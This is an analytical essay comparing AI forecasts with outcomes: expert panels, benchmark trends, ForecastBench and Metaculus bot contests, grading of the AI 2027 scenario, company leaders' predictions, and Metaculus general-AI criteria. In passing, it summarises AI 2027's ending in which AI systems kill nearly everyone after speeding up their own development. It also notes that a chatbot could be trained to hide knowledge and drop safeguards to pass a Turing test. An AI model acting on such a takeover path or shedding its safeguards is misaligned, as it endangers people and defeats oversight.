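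Within each field, though, people disagreed a great deal. Suppose expert *i*'s forecast has mean *μ*ᵢ and variance *σ*ᵢ², and all *n* experts count equally. The variance of their pooled forecast is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the second is their disagreement with each other. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. A fair number of the panel's members may therefore be close even when its median is badly wrong.

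### FrontierMath and the coding benchmark

The median expert forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Among the experts, 23% expected AI to reach 90% by 2030, which the organisers counted as saturation, compared with 6% of the public. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's median forecast had AI scores rising from 40.7% to 75% by 2030, a gain of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. Scores actually rose from 40.7% to 94% in about nine months, a gain of 3.1. An unknown part of that gain comes from Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026, since the panel had forecast scores on the uncorrected version.

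Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. At least six months before him, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

The second benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, consists of competitive programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, between 20 November and 20 December 2025 the panel forecast scores on the benchmark's hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

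The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. A later model might do worse on a later set, but the question counts the best score any model has reached, so the institute says it will resolve at 33% or higher.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the four leading models had each solved one problem (7%), but together they had solved three (20%). GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the combined total by two problems, from 20% to 33%. That is a much smaller jump than the one from 7% to 33%.

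Luck also matters because the set is small. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem, which is what the median expert expected of the best model in 2026, would still solve five or more of the 15 about one time in twenty. If ten such models took the test, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one of them solved five or more, and its score would be the one that counted under the rule. So the 33% alone is weak evidence that the experts were wrong about 2026.

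However, Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight of 15 problems, and a model with a 14% chance on each would solve that many less than once in 2,000 tries. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, again above most of the panel. The top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so some panellists may still prove about right on the size of the gain, even if they were wrong about its speed.

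### Time horizons and working hours

By spring 2026 the panel had seen these results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists forecast METR's longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and the year when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the median forecasts, using the middle of the forecast year.

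| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Year for eight hours | Implied doubling time to end of 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and within 10% of the experts' forecast. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he thought this forecast was on track.

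The forecasts for eight hours look even more cautious. All three groups expected the horizon to double in seven or eight months and then grow much more slowly. If it doubled every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The implied doubling times are rough because the median forecaster may differ between the two questions, but the experts' nearly fivefold slowdown is too large for that to explain.

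The panel made a different kind of error in forecasting AI use at work. It mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of US work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The survey had shown respondents a baseline of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The panel underestimated the level because the baseline was too low, but it overestimated growth, forecasting a doubling when the share grew by about 40% from the new baseline.

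The same spring survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters had started out more doubtful than the experts, as they had in 2022, but by 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

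### A share of panellists reported as a probability

One of the first surveys described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer and outperforms any human software engineer. According to the survey report, first released in November 2025, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

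The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Two readers pointed out that this is a forecast of vote share, and someone who expects a party to win 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily give it a 55% chance of winning.

The organisers score these answers by squared error, so a panellist's best answer is the average share they expect. Let *p* be their probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel they think would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway. Then

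$$\text{best answer} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Someone who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, with *a* at 80% and *b* at 15%, should answer 21.5%. Someone who thinks it is 23% likely and trusts the panel to judge perfectly should answer 23%. Their answers are almost the same, although the second person thinks rapid progress is more than twice as likely.

It is also unclear whether respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with a plain probability. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell what each respondent meant.

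The institute asked in this way because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the votes can be counted and the panellists' forecasts scored against them. It also noted that the error affected one question and did not change its main findings. One of the two readers suggested asking panellists for their own probability as well as a forecast of the panel's vote, which would have kept the forecasts scorable and shown what people believed.

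Another criticism was that the "slow" scenario was not very slow. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and anyone who expected less progress still had to choose that scenario. The original report, however, described it as progress levelling off close to where it already was.

In spring 2026 the institute again used the panel as judge, but asked a clearer question. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as a system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

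### When AI will out-forecast the superforecasters

The panel has also forecast when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, where Karger and colleagues had found that the language models of 2024 were well behind. Every two weeks the institute gives AI systems 500 new yes/no questions. A computer uses data series to generate half of them, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual next month. The rest, such as whether a person will step on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. A system's score is the average of its Brier scores on the two halves.

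The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, so newer models have never faced the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how they adjust for this. For questions from data series, they fit a model of the form

$$\text{Brier}_{iq} = a_i + d_q + \varepsilon_{iq},$$

where *a*ᵢ measures how far forecaster *i* tends to be off, *d*_q is the difficulty of question *q*, and the last term is chance. For market questions, they take the difficulty from how well the market itself did. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared questions with slightly older models, which shared questions with models older still, and this chain links it to the superforecasters of 2024. Each link adds some error.

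In October 2025 the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.081, and the best AI score was GPT-4.5's 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued linearly, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues compared this projection with two guesses from a recent podcast, in which the election forecaster Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

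The straight-line extrapolation gave earlier dates for each half of the test than for the whole, March 2026 for market questions and June 2026 for data questions. The overall score averages the two halves, and a different model led on each, so no single model's average combined both leading scores. The choice of what to extrapolate therefore changed the projected date by several months.

When the panel answered a few months later, the median superforecaster named 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. These dates are later than November 2026 partly because the question was about beating a score, which takes longer than matching it. Even so, the experts' date implies that progress would slow a lot.

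The panellists expressed more doubt in their explanations than in their forecast dates. Some superforecasters expected an early win for AI because the human score was frozen in 2024 and dozens of systems kept trying to pass it. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" because it requires restraint and good calibration on many odd questions.

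### Parity, and the objections to it

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models forecast, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

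The parity test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability was 0.41 for Cassi AI and about 0.15 for the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These figures are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small human lead that the data are too noisy to reveal. The Forecasting Research Institute considered parity a better interpretation than victory, and the superforecasters still ranked first overall, so the panel's question about beating them was still open. The trend estimate put parity about four months too late, which was far better than Silver's guess and probably better than the panel's medians.

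In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' services, rejected the claim. It objected that the superforecasters of July 2024 had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Teams had done better than individuals in randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project. The objection is sound, and it means that the benchmark sets the human standard too low, though by how much is unknown.

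Good Judgment also complained about the questions. Answering some of those from prediction markets, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, takes a database more than judgement about an unprecedented event. GPT-4.5 had also relied on the market price, which the organisers showed it for each question. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

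Copying market prices cannot fully explain Cassi AI's result, because GPT-4.5 copied them almost perfectly and still trailed the superforecasters on market questions. But the prices GPT-4.5 saw were about ten days old when it answered. A system that searches the web could find the current price, or a newer market on the same event, and Good Judgment is right that nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from doing so.

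Its best evidence was a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the forecasts were 100% from the superforecasters, in the low 90s from the market and below 90% from the AI. That is a small difference on one event, since a forecaster at 92% would have lost only 0.08 on the log score.

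### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus runs a test that avoids the frozen baseline. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI entrants, or bots, and Metaculus keeps the professionals' answers hidden. It picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot cannot get into the team through luck on the questions that count. It then combines each team's forecasts. For a yes/no question the comparison is

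$$\text{head-to-head score} = 100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}},$$

where each *p* is the probability the team gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season. The third column translates them into how much more probability the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome, as if all questions were yes/no.

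| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals' edge in probability | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 22% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The professionals have won every season, but their last two wins were too narrow to be strong evidence that they are better. If the teams had been equally good in summer 2026, a gap at least as large as the one observed would have appeared 93.5% of the time. In mid-2025 the bots were doing worse than a year before, so extrapolating from those four seasons would not have predicted a near tie.

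For spring 2026, Metaculus published a fuller analysis of the 99 shared questions. The interval around −1.25 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the true difference could be a lead of several points for the professionals or a small lead for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The bots were behind on yes/no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numeric questions, though there were only 21 numeric questions.

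Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that spring. In the summer only four did, and Wilson counts six professionals in the top ten places. Adding more bots to the team did not help. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer because weak entrants made it worse.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so his interest is the opposite of Good Judgment's. He changed his mind because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, including reading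 election results in Amharic, and so needs less of the judgement that people use as a shortcut.

By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He then discussed other kinds of questions, starting with conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Metaculus's contests don't test the long-range questions that LEAP asks either, because the contest questions resolve within months.

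## AI 2027 and the forecasts of company leaders

Most of LEAP's panellists expected less progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described much faster progress and gave figures that people could check within months. The heads of AI companies made equally bold forecasts, usually in a sentence or two and without a probability.

### A story with dates in it

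*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025, make its research on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026, and surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and events have so far tested only these extrapolations. From 2027 the AI in the story speeds up its own development, and the team thought this part could go up to five times faster or slower than they had written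 it.

### Measuring the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their figures for 2025. For each one, the AI Futures Project estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It is easiest to understand as a ratio of times:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the story took to reach a level}}{\text{time the world took to reach it}}.$$

In AI 2027, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. The forecast time was roughly 42% of the actual time, close to the 44% that the authors reported.

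| Measure | Forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October | 0.44 |
| Coding time horizon | Two different curves | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rising through 2025 | About the level assumed for the start | 0.17 |

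Averaging these into one number requires a choice about weights. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75% (the median is 84%). Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives between 58% and 66%. The authors preferred the second method and reported about 65%. If the seven computing forecasts had averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have averaged

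$$\frac{15 \times 0.75 - 7}{8} \approx 0.53.$$

The higher average therefore mostly reflects how many questions about data centres and chips the authors had happened to include.

The SWE-bench forecast looks worst, since AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points from a starting score of 72% and the actual gain was 2.5. As in the AI Digest survey, the high starting score explains part of the miss. Measured from 62%, the best score of December 2024 under that survey's rules, the gain was 12.5 points out of a predicted 23.

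The time-horizon result has two values because AI 2027 published a graph with an incorrect curve, which did not match any run of its forecasting model. The actual trend was at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, and 1.04 times the pace of a central run among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The higher figure is a fair test of the model, but a forecast should normally be graded as published, and readers in April 2025 saw the incorrect curve.

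### Seventeen per cent

The lowest multiplier is for how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. AI 2027 calls this speedup the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and defines a value of 1.5 to mean that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the forecast's most important component and that it was at only 17% of the predicted pace.

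Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the figure mostly reflects a change in their estimate of the starting point. After they published, a METR study led them to think AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario, so the calculation showed almost no movement. Kokotajlo thought the forecast's slope was about right but the whole line was too high.

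That is a reasonable defence of the trend. It also means that the AI in the story had a head start, and a company whose AI helps less has further to go to automate research. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the authors were comparing two of their own estimates.

### From 65% to 75%

By July 2026, with more data, the project put the pace at about 75%. Todd gives the project's range as 70 to 90%. The fuller update left out the old forecasts of mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, so some of the rise probably comes from a change in what the project counted. But valuations had also roughly caught up with the story's trend by spring 2026, and revenue had moved well ahead of it. In the story, the largest company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was then about $65 billion.

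A multiplier can also be turned into dates. The story's rapid takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace these become

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months},$$

or late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75% they become August 2027 and December 2028. The authors moved the February dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. The arithmetic assumes that the AI would start to speed up its own development on cue, which the 2025 results can't confirm.

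### The most likely year and the median year

AI 2027 described the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. A pace of 65% is therefore not as poor a result as it would be if the story had described their median.

A forecaster might give superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with smaller chances in later years. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030 (the median), because the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

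The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when he began writing and 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The two authors' median forecasts for when AI will surpass people at everything were mid-2028 and mid-2031. Relative to reaching that point at the end of 2027, these dates imply paces of about 0.85 (33/39 months) and 0.44 (33/75 months). The measured pace of 0.65 to 0.75 lies between them, so the 2025 results were unsurprising compared with those medians.

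Several newspapers missed this distinction and greatly overstated how much the forecasts had changed. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Comparing the new median with the year in the scenario's title makes the delay look a year longer. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035.

A story also can't consist of the likeliest event at every step. Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chose the likelier outcome would never include one, yet over two years the chance of at least one is

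$$1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 52\%.$$

He thought the team should probably have included more strange events.

### Grading one's own forecast

The authors wrote the predictions, estimated some of the outcomes and chose how to average them, but they published every grade in a spreadsheet and preferred the less flattering average. Their qualitative grades were more generous. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams, and they judged the spirit of this prediction correct although they saw no especially large use of either. They admitted a clearer miss on competition, because they had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and by the end of 2025 the gap was at most two months.

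*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind the story. That is close to the 65% figure, because if something forecast three months ahead happens a month late, progress has run at three quarters of the expected pace.

### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said he thought that within three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

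The deadline was therefore September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed. Fortune (2026) called it largely true of Anthropic but not of code overall, since AI wrote about 20 to 40% of the code in most other businesses. The magazine gave the deadline as six to nine months, three months longer than Amodei said. Its evidence for Anthropic was a single product, Claude Cowork. Anthropic said in early 2026 that Claude had written almost all of that product, but this doesn't show what share of the company's code Claude was writing the previous September.

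Whether he was right depends mainly on what "the code" means. It most naturally means code in general, and in that case he was wrong by a wide margin. If he meant his own company's code, he was roughly right, perhaps some months late. His twelve-month forecast is harder to prove wrong because "may" allows for either outcome.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worded a similar forecast more carefully in 2025. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts", meaning Meta's own efforts, and he excluded autocomplete. The forecast has a threshold, a deadline and a defined body of code, but only Meta has the data to check it.

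Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the year "may see the first AI agents" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". The Ledger grades this as missed too. But by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year, so some companies were paying for agents that did real work, though whether their output changed "materially" is a matter of opinion.

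Whether a forecast is graded as correct can depend as much on the grader's wording as on the forecaster's. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The Ledger marks him wrong because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it does not settle whether software reads scans better than radiologists, which was his forecast.

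The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one success, the olympiad gold medal. This is weak evidence about the forecasters' general judgement, since the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. None of the leaders' statements above came with a probability, so calculating a Brier score requires guessing one. Amodei's forecast about code would score 0.49 if "I think" meant 70% and 0.81 if it meant 90%.

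### Deadlines that stretch

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely so that the prediction could turn out true or false, and then gave it about a 6% chance. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. If early 2027 passes without such a system, the result will favour the 6% forecast over an even-odds forecast by 0.94 to 0.50, a factor of less than two. If the system arrives, the result will favour the even-odds forecast by a factor of about eight.

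Looking back in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin would be excellent for a forecast of general AI made a decade ahead, but it is several times longer than the period covered by a forecast of three to six months.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. By that rule, Amodei's outer deadline extends to September 2026. The correction is useful, but Todd worked it out after seeing the results, and its range is so wide that an event could take three times as long as predicted and still fit. It also doesn't clarify whose code Amodei meant.

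### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. He imagined 2022, then assumed that year had gone as he described and imagined 2023, and so on up to 2026. He went through the results with an interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The table compares some of his claims with what happened.

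| Claim in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2023: training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue can repay it in about a year | Broadly right |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | About 3 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2 |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| 2024: the chip shortage eases as new factories open | It got worse |
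| 2025: AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero did well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
| 2025: developers make models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2026: AI assistants finally work | Right |
| 2026: the internet splits into territories with their own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, found 19 of the 35 claims for 2022 to 2024 wholly correct. The share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year's forecast builds on guesses about the year before. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's later co-author. Still, Kokotajlo got the order of chatbots, step-by-step reasoning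 and agents right; a forecaster who merely assumed that the conditions of 2021 would continue could not have done so.

The grader had the impression that the technical claims did better than those about society. Nardo (2026) draws the same contrast in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, but bases it partly on that evaluation and Kokotajlo's own account, so it is not independent confirmation. Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast capabilities by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but have no such line for politics.

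In 2021 Kokotajlo thought technology companies leaned left and were using moderation to steer debate. He expected AI to make this more effective, and he expected conservatives to respond by building their own networks. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies became neutral or moved towards Donald Trump. Kokotajlo says he "basically missed" on AI propaganda, though he thinks nobody outside the companies and the bot farms has the data to measure it. He also underestimated adoption, expecting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 when, by his account, there were already billions.

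Nardo finds the same division in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track. *AI 2027* also forecast that China's government would start merging the country's AI companies and computing power into one national effort in mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with one another that December.

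## Metaculus's general AI questions and other disputed resolutions

Company leaders who forecast general AI mostly left the term undefined. Metaculus has two questions that define it in detail. One, from January 2020, is about "weakly general" AI, and the other is a harder question about general AI. About 1,800 people have forecast on each, and both were still open in the second half of 2026. People disagree about whether the weaker question needs better AI to resolve or only needs somebody to run the tests.

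### The criteria

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when someone would first build, test and publicly announce such a system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's full text. The criteria for the harder question appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that is supposed to follow Metaculus's rules.

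| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; one demonstration is enough |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | On MMLU, 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject |
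| Exam or programming | 75th percentile of students on the full SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, with one answer per problem |
| Game or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

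In a Turing test, judges hold conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. The SAT is a US college admissions exam, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

Both questions also require a "unified" system, one that could explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while playing the game. A developer therefore cannot meet the criteria by combining four specialised programs.

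A developer can settle either question by demonstrating the system or by making a "confident credible statement" that it could meet the criteria. If people contest a claim on the weaker question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority. On the harder question, such a committee can decide even without a demonstration or a developer's claim. Read literally, the rules could let three people resolve that question before any robot had assembled a car.

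The outcome is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. That could be long before anyone judged that the system qualified.

The criteria for the harder question have become easier to meet. By February 2026, the MMLU criterion required only a 90% average, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Under the older wording, a system that averaged 92% would have failed if it scored 74% in a single subject. The Manifold market still showed the older wording but was meant to use the "same criteria", so its traders could not tell which version would apply.

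### How the dates moved

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, March 2023) reported the forecasts in the first row of the table. The other forecasts are medians from Metaculus's pages or Longterm Wiki's copies of them.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
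| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast for the harder question barely changed in three years, then moved almost two years earlier within a few months. The median for the weaker question, by contrast, was a little over two years away in March 2023, 1.8 years away in July 2025, and two years away in both October 2025 and June 2026.

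If forecasters had been waiting for AI to reach a known level, the date should have stayed roughly fixed and the distance should have shrunk. A constant distance makes more sense if they saw about the same chance every year that someone would run the tests and announce the result. A median two years away implies an annual chance of

$$1 - 0.5^{1/2} \approx 29\%.$$

On that assumption, the 25th percentile would fall at ten months and the 75th at four years. In June 2026 Metaculus showed them at about five months and nearly six years. The crowd therefore seems to have included both people who expected an announcement very soon and people who expected none for a long time.

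Some forecasters may also have predicted when their own idea of general AI would arrive, rather than an AI that meets the question's criteria. A third Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Its median in the latest Metaculus listing was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027, the forecast for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI. In October 2025 the same calculation gave a date three years before the general AI forecast. Adding medians is crude, and only 357 people answered the third question. But it is hard to see why superintelligence would arrive before an AI that can assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires, unless many forecasters were paying little attention to the criteria.

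### The prize, the exam and the game

The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, describes the 2018 final. Four judges each questioned every program, alongside a human, for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The last contest, in 2019, had no judges.

Even a perfect imitation would often have lost. Suppose a program is so human that each judge can only toss a coin. Its chance of fooling at least two of the four is

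$$1 - \frac{1+4}{16} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 69\%.$$

A much weaker program that fools each judge 30% of the time would still win silver in about 35% of contests. Neither program "reliably" passes, and the criteria don't specify how many wins would count as reliable.

Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as ambiguous in March 2025 because the question depended on the prize, which had ended. The weaker general AI question could still resolve because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, but nobody is responsible for running one. Its criterion links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which closed with its 791 forecasters at 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024.

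The May 2023 post argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep probing it. Forecasters then gave a 25% chance that all four criteria would be met by July 2024, which the post found hard to imagine. The criteria were not all met by then, as the post expected, but forecasters had also considered that the more likely outcome.

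A program can also fail the test by knowing too much. Few people know the exact population of Norway, so a program that does must pretend not to. A judge could also identify most commercial chatbots by asking for something dangerous and getting a polite refusal. A developer could probably train both habits away, but would need a reason to build a product that hides its knowledge and drops its safeguards.

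Current models can score far above the SAT criterion's threshold, which was 600 in 2016, but the criterion also limits how many SAT exams can be in the training data. Developers train on huge amounts of web text and rarely publish a list of what it contains. A leading model's training data almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, and a company would gain no commercial benefit from filtering them out. The Winograd criterion has no such limit, so a model that had memorised the test could pass it.

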